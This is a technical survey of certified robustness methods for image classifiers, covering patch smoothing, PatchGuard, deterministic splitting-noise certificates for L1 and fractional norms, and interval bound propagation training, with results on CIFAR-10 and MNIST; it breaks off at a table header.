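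When Levine and Feizi applied scattered ablation to the 5 by 5 patch, they certified at most 13.28% of CIFAR-10 images, with 25 pixels kept. The smoothed classifier still recognised 68% of the unaltered images, so the main obstacle was the vote threshold rather than a lack of information. The majority condition required the winning class to have more than 96.5% of the vote. The margin condition would have helped little, since it requires a lead of 93 percentage points. With 50 pixels kept, the majority condition would have required more than 100% of the vote, so certified accuracy was zero. On MNIST, the best certified accuracy was 7.58%, with five pixels kept and a clean accuracy of only 32%.

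Levine and Feizi also tested intermediate cases on MNIST. Two separate columns of width 1 contain as many pixels as one band of width 2, but the patch can touch 33% of the copies instead of 21%, and certified accuracy falls from 53.22% to 39.18%. With three separate columns, the patch can touch 46% of the copies, and certified accuracy is 9.36%. Splitting a block lowers certified accuracy less, with two blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reaching 43.40%, against 44.04% for the best single block.

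### Choosing the width of the band

A wider band shows the base classifier more of the image, but the patch also touches more copies. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, with a 5 by 5 patch and a threshold of 0.3. In the table, the leading class is assumed to win ties.

| Band width | Copies touched, of 32 | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
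|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.58% | 50.94% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 77.70% | 54.14% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.04% | 58.08% |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 87.90% | 56.26% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.68% | 52.90% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.26% | 45.12% |

Clean accuracy rises with band width because the base classifier recognises wider bands more easily. Certified accuracy also depends on the required lead, which grows by two votes for each extra pixel of width. Up to width 4, better recognition adds enough votes to make up for this. Beyond that, the required lead grows faster than the leads of typical images, so certified accuracy falls.

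At width 11, nearly all the copies have to agree, yet 45% of the images still get a certificate. The heavy overlap between bands probably helps, since neighbouring copies show almost the same pixels and tend to receive the same label. At width 13, no image could get a certificate, because the required lead would be 34 votes and there are only 32.

The width with the highest certified accuracy may not be the best choice. Moving from width 4 to width 6 raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points and lowers certified accuracy by 1.8 points, a trade-off many users would accept.

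On 5,000 separate test images, the version with width 4 had a clean accuracy of 83.82% and a certified accuracy of 57.58%. Salman and colleagues later confirmed that width 4 is best on CIFAR-10 and that certified accuracy drops steeply for wider bands. Levine and Feizi also tried different patch sizes, including some larger than 9 by 9 pixels, and found that the best width hardly changed, so one trained network can be used for a range of patch sizes.

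### Columns and blocks compared

On CIFAR-10, block smoothing works best with blocks of 12 by 12 pixels. A 5 by 5 patch then touches 256 of the 1,024 copies, exactly the same share as for bands of width 4. Very small blocks are much less likely than narrow bands to overlap the patch, but they are nearly useless for recognition. A single-pixel block overlaps the patch in 2.4% of its positions, while a band of any width does so in at least 5 of its 32 positions, or 15.6%.

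At these settings, block smoothing has higher clean accuracy than column smoothing (86.38% against 84.04%) but certifies fewer images (56.08% against 58.08%), because fewer of its correct predictions have a large enough lead over the other classes to be certified.

The difference is larger on MNIST, where the best certified accuracy is 53.22% with vertical bands and 44.04% with blocks. The bands are 2 pixels wide and contain 56 pixels, while the blocks measure 8 by 8 and contain 64. Levine and Feizi found that the base classifier was much more accurate on the bands despite their smaller area. This is probably because a band spans the full height of the image and can miss the digit only horizontally, whereas a block can also miss it vertically. The best certified accuracy with horizontal bands was 45.32%.

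Blocks also require $h$ times as many runs of the base classifier as columns. Salman and colleagues made blocks practical on ImageNet by placing them only at every few positions, and still found columns better.

### When a copy should abstain

On MNIST, the voting threshold matters because some bands are entirely black. Suppose 10 of the 28 bands in an image of an eight are black, and the base classifier labels the other 18 correctly. If it must assign a class to each black band and always assigns "one", the vote is 18 to 10. With bands of width 2, the patch touches 6 bands, so the lead of 8 falls short of the required 12. If the classifier abstains on black bands, the vote is 18 to 0 and the image gets a certificate.

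The same problem is extreme for very small blocks on MNIST. With blocks of up to 3 by 3 pixels, if each copy must vote for one class, clean and certified accuracy are both 10.80%, as expected from a classifier that gives every image the same label. If a class must instead reach a threshold to get a vote, clean accuracy is 9.76% and certified accuracy is zero. Probably no class reaches the threshold, so all classes tie at zero votes and the tie-break always returns the digit 0.

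On CIFAR-10, where bands are rarely empty and the threshold matters little, forced votes give the best block result. Abstaining can reduce the number of images certified when the required lead is very large. On MNIST with bands of width 9, the leading class needs a lead of 26 votes out of 28, so it cannot get a certificate if more than two copies don't vote for it. Forced votes certify 17.28% of the images at this width, compared with 8.16% for a threshold of 0.3.

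### Using the position of the votes

The condition of a $2T$ lead assumes that all the touched copies had voted for the leader. But the touched copies lie next to each other, and some of them may already have voted for a rival. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, illustrate this with 11 copies in a row, of which a patch can touch any three neighbours. The votes, with C for correct and W for wrong, are

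$$\text{C C W C C W C C W C C}.$$

The correct class leads by 8 votes to 3, a margin of 5, which is below the required 6. But any three neighbouring copies include exactly one that is already wrong, so the attacker can change only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins by 6 to 5.

A tighter certificate checks each patch position separately. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this check as a comparison of two bounds. The leader's bound counts only its votes from copies the patch does not touch, while a rival's bound counts its votes from untouched copies plus one vote for every touched copy. The image is certified if the leader is ahead at every patch position. In the CIFAR-10 example, the votes of 19, 7, 4 and 2 can pass this check if the rivals' votes are spread evenly around the image and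 the leader wins ties. The result depends on the order of the votes, which the plain count leaves out.

PatchGuard also changes how the classifier predicts a class. For each class, it finds the window of $T$ neighbouring copies that gives the class the most support, removes that support, and adds up the rest. The classifier then predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

This masking prevents the attacker from adding support for a rival. Let $t$ be the rival's support outside the touched copies, and let $e$ be the support that the attacker creates inside them. The classifier removes the window with the most support, which contains some amount $e' \ge e$. The rival is left with

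$$t + e - e' \;\le\; t.$$

The leader loses its support in the touched copies to the attacker, and then its best remaining window to the mask. For a certificate, what is left must exceed $t$ for every rival and every patch position. The check without masking gives the rival $T$ extra votes instead of removing that window from the leader. Since a window of $T$ copies can hold at most $T$ votes, masking never makes the certificate harder to obtain.

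Xiang and colleagues tested PatchGuard on CIFAR-10 with bands of width 4. It certified 57.7% of the images against a 5 by 5 patch, compared with 56.2% for column smoothing, and 69.2% against a 2 by 2 patch, compared with 68.9%. For the larger patch, its clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 84.6% compared with 83.9%, but an unprotected ResNet-50 reached 97.0%. A better base classifier gives larger gains. Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 67.6% by using a vision transformer with the plain vote count.

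Masking has the weakness of building an assumed patch size into the classifier. For a 2 by 2 patch and bands of width 4, the mask removes 5 neighbouring copies. A 5 by 5 patch touches 8, so the mask cannot cover them all and the proof fails. Salman and colleagues list PatchGuard's certified accuracy as 0% for any patch larger than the assumed one, and call its guarantees "brittle". The 0% means that the published proof gives no certificate, not that an attack would succeed on every image. When each copy's support lies between 0 and 1, as in the column version, one could still bound what the 3 uncovered copies add. But Xiang and colleagues also built a version on BagNet, a network that sums evidence from small regions of the image. That evidence has no upper limit, so a single uncovered region could outweigh all the others.

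A user can choose a larger mask to be safe, but this lowers certified accuracy against smaller patches. In the BagNet version on CIFAR-10, a mask made for 8 by 8 patches reduces it from 47.3% to 41.7% against 5 by 5 patches, and from 63.8% to 52.8% against 2 by 2 patches. Checking each patch position without masking avoids the problem because the prediction remains the ordinary vote.

Later work tightened the count further. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) enumerates the combinations of labels that one patch could produce, and checks whether the majority label stays the same in all of them. Zhou and colleagues consider classifiers that return the best $k$ classes instead of one. In their example, "panda" has 9 votes, "cat" and "dog" have 4 each, and the attacker can change 3 of the panda votes. Either rival could then overtake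 "panda" by 7 votes to 6, so checking each rival separately guarantees only that "panda" is in the top three. But for both rivals to draw level with "panda" at 6, they would need four extra votes in total, and the attacker can change only three, so "panda" is certain to stay in the top two.

### No protection against changes to the whole image

Column smoothing gives no certificate against L-infinity attacks. They can touch every copy, so the required lead would be twice the number of copies.

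Levine and Feizi measured empirical robustness on 500 CIFAR-10 test images. The vote count has no usable gradient because votes change in whole numbers, so they attacked the average of the base classifier's scores instead. In the patch attack, they also checked after every step whether the actual vote had changed. Column smoothing was much more robust to patches than an unprotected ResNet-18, but its accuracy under L-infinity changes was somewhat lower than the unprotected network's. Its true robustness could be lower still, since an attack on the averaged scores may miss changes that would overturn the vote.

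## Splitting noise and deterministic certificates for norm-bounded changes

Against changes limited by the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, smoothing methods add noise to the pixels instead of hiding them. This usually creates too many possible noisy copies of an image to classify them all. For L1 changes, Levine and Feizi (2021) designed noise that needs only a few thousand copies and works with any base classifier (*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*).

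### Why additive noise resists counting

The best earlier L1 method adds independent random noise, drawn uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, to every input value. Let $p_c(x)$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ that the base classifier assigns to class $c$. A change $\delta$ to the image can alter this share by at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$.

Computing the share exactly would mean labelling a noisy copy of the image for every combination of noise values. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and noise in whole brightness steps, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has about 255 possible noise values. That makes $255^{3072}$ copies, or about $10^{7393}$.

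Adding the same random number to every input value would leave only 255 copies, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Levine and Feizi show this with two-pixel images. Their base classifier outputs 1 if the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The images $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ are an L1 distance of 0.4 apart, so under the guarantee with $\lambda = 0.5$, their shares of ones should differ by at most 40 percentage points.

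| Noise | Share of ones at (0.8, 0.2) | Share of ones at (0.6, 0.4) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate number for each pixel | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Same number for both pixels | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Adding a shared number brightens or darkens both pixels equally. Their difference stays at 0.6 in one image and 0.2 in the other, so the noise has no effect on this classifier.

### Cutting the range of each pixel

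Splitting noise replaces each pixel by the centre of the piece of the brightness range it falls in. For $\lambda \ge 0.5$, the procedure for one copy is:

1. For each input value $x_i$, draw a cut $s_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$.
2. If the cut is below 1, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces. Replace $x_i$ by $s_i/2$ if it lies in the lower piece and by $(1+s_i)/2$ if it lies in the upper one.
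3. If the cut is 1 or higher, replace $x_i$ by 0.5, whatever its value.
4. Give the result to the base classifier.

A cut at 0.5 changes a pixel of brightness 0.3 to 0.25, a cut at 0.2 changes it to 0.6, and a cut at 1.4 changes it to 0.5. When $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the cuts repeat every $2\lambda$, so the range has more than two pieces.

Suppose an attacker changes $x_i$ by $\delta_i$. The replaced value changes only if the cut falls between the old brightness and the new one. This gap has length $|\delta_i|$, and the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length $2\lambda$, so the replaced value changes with probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$.

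The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the *union bound*. Adding up over all input values gives

$$P[\text{the two copies differ}] \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} \;=\; \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

Where the copies are identical, the base classifier gives them the same label. The share of any class therefore changes by at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$. At worst the winner's share $p$ falls by this amount and the runner-up's share $q_2$ rises by it, so the prediction is safe, apart from ties, up to an L1 radius of

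$$R = \lambda\,(p - q_2).$$

The union bound holds for any dependence between the cuts. In the two-pixel example, one shared cut gives different copies for the two images only if it falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. The other 60% of the copies are identical, so the share of copies that any base classifier assigns to a given class differs by at most 40 percentage points between the two images.

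### From random cuts to a few thousand copies

Image files store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, which are $q = 255$ steps apart from black to white. Levine and Feizi place the cuts halfway between neighbouring levels, which leaves $2\lambda q$ possible positions for each cut. Independent cuts would still give $(2\lambda q)^d$ copies of an image with $d$ input values. Because the proof does not need independence, they tie all the cuts to a single number $s$:

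$$s_i = (s + v_i) \bmod 2\lambda.$$

The offsets $v_i$ are pseudorandom numbers that stay fixed during training and use. As $s$ runs through its $2\lambda q$ positions, every cut $s_i$ takes each position exactly once. The base classifier can therefore label all $2\lambda q$ copies, so the vote is exact. Levine and Feizi call the method Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise (DSSN).

The certificate works much like the one for column smoothing. When $\lambda$ is at least 0.5, moving one input value by one brightness step crosses one cut position, which alters exactly one copy. An attacker who makes $N$ steps in total, across any pixels, can alter at most $N$ copies. A lead of $2N$ votes therefore certifies the prediction if the winner also wins ties.

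Levine and Feizi report the noise level as $\sigma = \lambda/\sqrt{3}$, the standard deviation of the matching uniform noise. At their highest level, $\sigma = 3.5$, $\lambda$ is about 6.06 and there are 3,091 copies. An L1 radius of 4 allows $4 \times 255 = 1{,}020$ brightness steps, so the winning class must lead by 2,040 votes, or 66% of the total. If all the other votes went to one rival, the winner would need 83% of the vote. The largest possible radius at this noise level, given by a unanimous vote, is about 6.06.

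At this noise level, only 255 of a cut's 3,091 possible positions, or 8%, fall inside the brightness range. Each copy of a CIFAR-10 image therefore shows only whether roughly 253 of the image's 3,072 numbers are above or below their cuts. All the other numbers become 0.5.

The offsets change which 253 numbers these are from copy to copy. If all the cuts were equal, 2,836 of the 3,091 copies would be plain grey. The base classifier would give them all the same label whatever the image, so the smoothed classifier would always return that class.

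The constant classifier also shows that the radius can be smaller than necessary, since no attack can change its answer but the formula gives a radius of at most 6.06. Levine and Feizi prove that the bound on how far a class's share can move is the best possible, because some base classifier reaches it however the cuts are linked. But unlike the Gaussian radius of Cohen and colleagues, the DSSN radius isn't always the largest that could be certified from the vote shares.

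The choice of offsets made little difference. With three different random seeds, the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were within 0.65 points of one another. The proof requires changes to be in whole brightness steps, but an attacker who has to supply an ordinary image file can't make any other kind.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi compared DSSN with uniform noise at 15 noise levels, using the same network design and all 10,000 test images. They trained each network with and without *stability training*, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its noisy copy. The table shows each method's highest certified accuracy at each radius, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets.

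| L1 radius | Uniform noise, sampled | DSSN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.09% (78.79%) | 72.25% (81.50%) |
| 1 | 60.36% (74.27%) | 63.07% (77.85%) |
| 2 | 47.08% (63.32%) | 51.33% (67.98%) |
| 3 | 38.55% (57.49%) | 42.67% (57.16%) |
| 4 | 27.12% (57.49%) | 36.46% (54.96%) |

DSSN's advantage grows from about one point at radius 0.5 to more than nine at radius 4. The best DSSN classifier at radius 4 has slightly lower clean accuracy than its competitor, but without stability training, DSSN certifies 33.64% with a clean accuracy of 65.40%, which beats the best result for uniform noise on both measures.

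Both methods give up a lot of ordinary accuracy to certify these radii, whereas unprotected networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A radius of 4 is also a narrow threat model, since an attacker can only change four of an image's 3,072 colour values from minimum to maximum, or about a third of them by a single brightness step.

### How much comes from exact counting

DSSN differs from the older uniform method in both its noise and how it counts votes. To separate the two effects, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent cuts, estimating the vote from 100,000 samples as the uniform method does.

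At the lowest noise level, $\sigma = 0.15$, all three versions performed about equally, though with stability training uniform noise was slightly better than DSSN. At middle levels, uniform noise and sampled splitting noise performed nearly the same and DSSN beat both, so the gain came from exact counting. At high levels, the largest gap was between uniform noise and sampled splitting noise, so most of the gain came from the splitting noise.

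Most of the gain at middle levels probably comes from the margin condition, as with column smoothing, although Levine and Feizi attribute it to removing estimation error. That error is small, since with 100,000 samples the confidence bound is within about half a percentage point of the observed share. But the sampled versions use the majority condition, so if the winner has 45% of the vote and the runner-up 15%, they certify nothing, while DSSN with $\lambda = 3$ certifies a radius of 0.9.

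The gain at high levels has a different cause. Under uniform noise with $\lambda = 6.06$, any noisy value between $-5.06$ and $6.06$ could have come from any original brightness, so it contains no information. About 92% of the noisy values fall in this range, and the base classifier has to learn to ignore them. Splitting noise replaces them with the single value 0.5, which is much easier to ignore.

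A simple per-pixel formula turns uniform noise into splitting noise, so a network could in principle learn it. Levine and Feizi put a denoising network in front of the classifier and trained it in three ways, but the gap at high noise remained.

### Fractional norms

Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, extended the method to exponents $p$ between 0 and 1, where the size of a change is

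$$\Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1/2$, changing one number by 1 has size 1, while changing four numbers by 0.25 each has size 4, although both changes have an L1 size of 1. Fractional exponents thus assign a larger size to a change spread over many pixels than to a concentrated change of the same L1 size, which places them between L1 and L0.

In DSSN, the probability of a cut between two brightness values rises linearly with the distance between them. The extension also randomises the spacing of the cuts. Mixing spacings makes this probability rise steeply at first and then flatten, and a suitable mixture makes it follow $|\delta_i|^p/\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more noise. The rest of the proof uses the same union bound.

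Counting is harder here because the different spacings need different probabilities, but every copy's vote counts equally. Levine and Feizi used integer programming to find a list of equally weighted outcomes whose curve never exceeds the target. This required $1{,}000\alpha$ copies, or 18,000 at the highest setting. The approximation reduces accuracy somewhat but doesn't weaken the certificate, which needs only an upper limit on the probability of a cut.

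On CIFAR-10 with $p = 1/2$ and a radius of 40, which is enough to replace six numbers in an image completely, the method certified 42.26% of images with a clean accuracy of 60.44%. Converting DSSN's L1 certificates gave a certified share of 28.70% and a clean accuracy of 50.11%. Levine and Feizi present the method as a precaution, because nobody had yet used such attacks in practice.

### Disjoint groups of pixels against L0 attacks

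As $p$ approaches zero, every change to a pixel counts the same, however small it is. The method then becomes a simple form of ablation that divides the pixels into $\alpha$ fixed groups, with each copy of the image keeping one group and hiding the rest. Every pixel is visible in exactly one copy, so an attacker who changes $k$ pixels can affect at most $k$ copies, and a lead of $2k$ votes is safe if ties go to the original winner.

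Levine and Feizi's earlier randomised ablation gives somewhat stronger certificates than disjoint groups do. Suppose each copy keeps 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and the attacker changes 5. With random sets, the attacker affects 14.7% of the copies, because some copies contain more than one changed pixel. With 32 disjoint groups, the attacker can choose pixels from five different groups and affect 15.6%. However, the certificate from disjoint groups is deterministic and requires 32 copies instead of thousands.

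Column smoothing with bands of width 1 is one such division into 32 groups. A 5 by 5 patch touches only 5 of them, but an L0 attacker could change 25 pixels in 25 different bands.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces Box-NN, a classifier that does not use voting. It represents each class by boxes, each of which gives an allowed brightness range for every pixel. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, so it can be computed without trying subsets of pixels. Box-NN improved on earlier L0 certificates over a wide range of attack sizes, but only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small grey pictures of clothing.

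### Exact Gaussian smoothing for decision stumps

Gaussian noise can also give an exact vote if the base classifier is simple enough. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses an ensemble of *decision stumps*, each of which compares one input value with a threshold and returns one of two scores. The ensemble averages these scores to choose between two classes.

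Each stump depends on a single input value, and the noise on different values is independent. Horváth and colleagues group the stumps by the input value they use and compute the exact probability of every possible score for each group from the Gaussian distribution. They then add the groups one at a time, keeping a table of the probability of each running total. To limit the number of totals, they round all scores to a grid of about 100 levels. The final table gives the exact probability $p$ of the winning class, and the usual formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts it into a deterministic L2 radius. Uniform noise gives L1 certificates in the same way.

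Deterministic certification also removes the limit of about $3.8\sigma$ that using 100,000 samples places on the certified radius. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 5s, the average certified radius was 33.1% larger than with sampling. For 2s and 6s, Horváth and colleagues certified 89.6% of images at an L2 radius of 0.8, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method for decision stumps, and clean accuracy rose from 86.3% to 96.3%.

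The method depends on adding up a separate contribution from each input value. A deep network combines the input values in every layer, so this calculation doesn't work for deep networks. Horváth and colleagues tested only two-class problems, and their image tasks used small greyscale pictures.

### Why L2 is harder

DSSN's certificates cover some L2 changes. When every pixel value changes by a whole number of brightness steps, the total number of steps is never more than the sum of the squared changes. A certificate for 1,020 steps therefore covers every such change with an L2 norm up to $\sqrt{1020}/255$, or about 0.125. This is far below the radius of 0.75 that sampled Gaussian smoothing reached on many CIFAR-10 images.

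Designing the cuts for L2 directly does not help. The L2 norm adds up squared changes, so the probability of a cut between two values would have to stay below $\delta_i^2/\alpha$. For neighbouring brightness levels, that limit is $1/(255^2\alpha)$. A cut between black and white must fall in one of the 255 steps between them, so its total probability is at most

$$255 \times \frac{1}{255^2\,\alpha} = \frac{1}{255\,\alpha}.$$

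With $\alpha = 1$, a unanimous vote would give an L2 radius of about 0.71, but each copy would preserve the difference between black and white for only about 12 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting works for L1 and fractional exponents because a large change counts for no more than the total of the small steps that make it up. With squares, it counts for much more. Levine and Feizi therefore left deterministic certificates at ImageNet scale for exponents above 1, especially for L2, as an open problem.

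Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, smoothed the classifier with a polynomial instead of noise. For a function $f$ of one variable between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial is

$$B_n(f;x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} f\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\binom{n}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-k}.$$

This is an exact weighted average of $f$ over $n+1$ grid points. With $d$ variables the grid has $(n+1)^d$ points, so even $n = 1$ would require $2^{3072}$ evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image. Kao and colleagues therefore used a network to compress each image to five numbers and smoothed only the classifier that follows, which needs 32 grid points. They scaled the layers of the compressing network so that none can increase L2 distances. An L2 distance that is safe for the compressed versions should then also be safe for the images.

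On 500 CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy was 87.4%. Both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radii below 0.5 were higher than for the Gaussian methods in the comparison. The experiments left out ImageNet because of the cost.

The method always returns the same radius for the same image, but it doesn't prove that the radius is correct. A numerical solver searches for a point on the decision boundary, and if it misses the nearest one, the reported radius is too large. The equations also require every class except the top two to have zero probability, which may not be true at the nearest boundary point. The network's skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, can also increase distances even if the block alone cannot. Attacks on the smoothed model did not contradict the reported accuracies, but failed attacks don't prove that those accuracies hold against every attack.

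*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to remove randomness at test time. The method draws the random numbers once, stores them, and reuses them for every image. The number of stored draws has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can make. For L-infinity changes of up to 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, there are up to $17^{3072}$ altered images. If the randomised classifier is right at least 60% of the time on each of them, the paper's formula gives about 87 million draws for a failure probability of 0.001. The resulting classifier is deterministic, but its guarantee is still probabilistic because the stored draws could be unlucky.

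More recent work on L2 smoothing has either kept the sampled estimate or replaced it with an analytic calculation. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still described randomised smoothing as built around a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the sampling of noisy images with calculations on a small set of class probabilities, and does not require training on noisy images. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that its certificates are valid.

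### L-infinity changes

L-infinity changes are hard to certify because images have so many input values. Moving all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step produces an L1 change of about 12, twice the largest radius DSSN can certify at its highest tested noise level. Sampling does not solve this problem either. Kao and colleagues cite two 2020 results showing that the largest L-infinity radius smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

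Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 with DSSN would require a $\lambda$ of at least 96, even with a unanimous vote. The classifier would have to label about 49,000 copies, each containing information about only 16 of the image's 3,072 numbers.

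## How interval bound propagation certifies and trains a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is well suited to L-infinity changes, which are very hard for smoothing, because each input value can vary from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$ independently of the others. Chiang and colleagues later adapted IBP to patches.

### The rules

Most layers of an image classifier are affine, which means that they multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and add constants $b$. For these layers, Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre $\mu$ and its half-width $r$. The ranges after the layer are

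$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The signs do not matter for the half-width because the attacker can move each input in either direction.

Between the affine layers, the network applies a function to each unit separately, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP only has to apply it to the endpoints of each unit's range. A range from $l$ to $u$ becomes a range from $\text{ReLU}(l)$ to $\text{ReLU}(u)$.

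After the last layer, every class score has a lower bound $\underline{z}$ and an upper bound $\overline{z}$. The image gets a certificate for the true class $y$ if

$$\underline{z}_y > \overline{z}_c \quad \text{for every other class } c.$$

A small example network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output is the sum of two hidden units, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$.

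| Quantity | Centre and half-width | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 ± 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 ± 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 1 ± 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Output | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The true range of the output is only 0.8 to 1.2, because the output is $2x_1$ when $x_1$ is the larger input and $x_1 + x_2$ otherwise. Suppose this output is the score of a rival class and the true class always scores 1.3. Then no allowed change can alter the prediction, but IBP cannot certify it.

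### Where the slack comes from

Every range in the table is exact except the last. An output of 1.4 would require the first hidden unit to be 0.2, which needs $x_2 = 0.4$, and the second to be 1.2, which needs $x_2 = 0.6$. IBP keeps a range for each hidden unit but does not track how the units depend on the same inputs, so it adds up extremes that cannot occur together. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simpler example. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

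Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this slack by a ratio they call *tightness*, which is the width of the smallest possible range divided by the width of IBP's range. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a network of affine layers without ReLU, both half-widths have a simple formula:

$$r_{\text{exact}} = |W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\,r, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,r.$$

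The exact formula multiplies the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects can cancel. IBP takes the absolute values of the weights at every layer, which prevents this cancellation. Without its ReLUs, the tiny network computes $(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1$. The exact half-width is 0.2 and IBP gives 0.4, so the tightness is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$.

Each added layer multiplies the looseness of IBP's ranges. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, the average tightness is about 0.056, which makes IBP's ranges 18 times too wide. With six layers, each at least 500 units wide, Mao and colleagues' result implies that the ranges are more than 5,000 times too wide. Rescaling the weights does not help, because it changes the true width and IBP's width by the same factor. Tightness also fell steeply with depth in their experiments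 with untrained ReLU networks.

The slack in IBP's bounds depends on the network's weights and not only on the function they compute. Baader and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function, with values between 0 and 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP returns a range from 0 to 1.5 for one network and from 0 to 1 for the other. Training can therefore search for weights that give narrow ranges.

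### Training on the worst case

An ordinary network learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the true class scores low compared with its rivals. Gowal and colleagues compute the same loss a second time on *worst-case scores*, in which the true class has its lower bound and every other class has its upper bound. The total is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y),$$

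where $z$ stands for the ordinary scores, $\hat z(\epsilon)$ for the worst-case scores, and $\kappa$ for the weight of the ordinary loss. The loss function $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers.

Suppose the true class scores 3 on the unaltered image, with a range from 2 to 4, and the only other class scores 2, with a range from 1 to 3. The ordinary loss is $\ln(1+e^{2-3}) = 0.31$. In the worst case, the true class scores 2 and the other class scores 3, which gives a loss of $\ln(1+e^{3-2}) = 1.31$. If training narrows both ranges to a quarter of a point on each side, the worst-case loss falls to 0.47, although the ordinary scores have not changed. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by narrowing the ranges as well as by moving the scores apart.

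Earlier attempts to train with interval bounds were unstable. Gowal and colleagues found that $\epsilon$ has to start at zero and grow slowly. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 5,000 steps without perturbations, raised $\epsilon$ evenly over the next 50,000 steps, and continued at the full radius until step 100,000. Over the same period, they lowered $\kappa$ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, whichever worked better. The final training radius was 10% larger than the radius they wanted to certify.

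Without the gradual increase in $\epsilon$, none of the MNIST networks learned anything at a radius of 0.4. The best accuracy was 11.35%, about the same as always predicting one digit. The ranges of an untrained network are so wide that the worst-case scores contain almost no information about the image. Starting with a very small $\epsilon$ keeps the scores usable while the network learns to recognise digits, and the weights can then adapt as the radius grows.

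Gowal and colleagues also merged the last affine layer with the final check. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the true class scores $2h + 0.5$, and its rival scores $h$. If IBP bounds the two scores separately, the true class can score as low as 0.5 and the rival as high as 1, so the check fails. But the true class's lead is $h + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5. Bounding this difference directly gives a certificate, because the shared part of the two scores cancels before IBP computes any ranges.

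Merging helped small networks most, apparently because larger ones can adapt their weights to tighten the bounds without it. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, merging alone lowered the smallest network's verified error rate by 3.88 percentage points. Switching the loss function to cross-entropy without merging lowered it by 4.42 points, and doing both lowered it by 5.15.

### How tight the bound becomes

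To see how loose the interval bounds still were after training, Gowal and colleagues verified the same networks again with an integer-programming solver, a form of complete verification. They gave the solver ten minutes per image, and if it ran out of time and a simpler method also failed, they counted the image as an error. The table also gives the error rate under a standard attack, which is a lower bound on the true error rate.

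| Dataset and radius | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, complete verification | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
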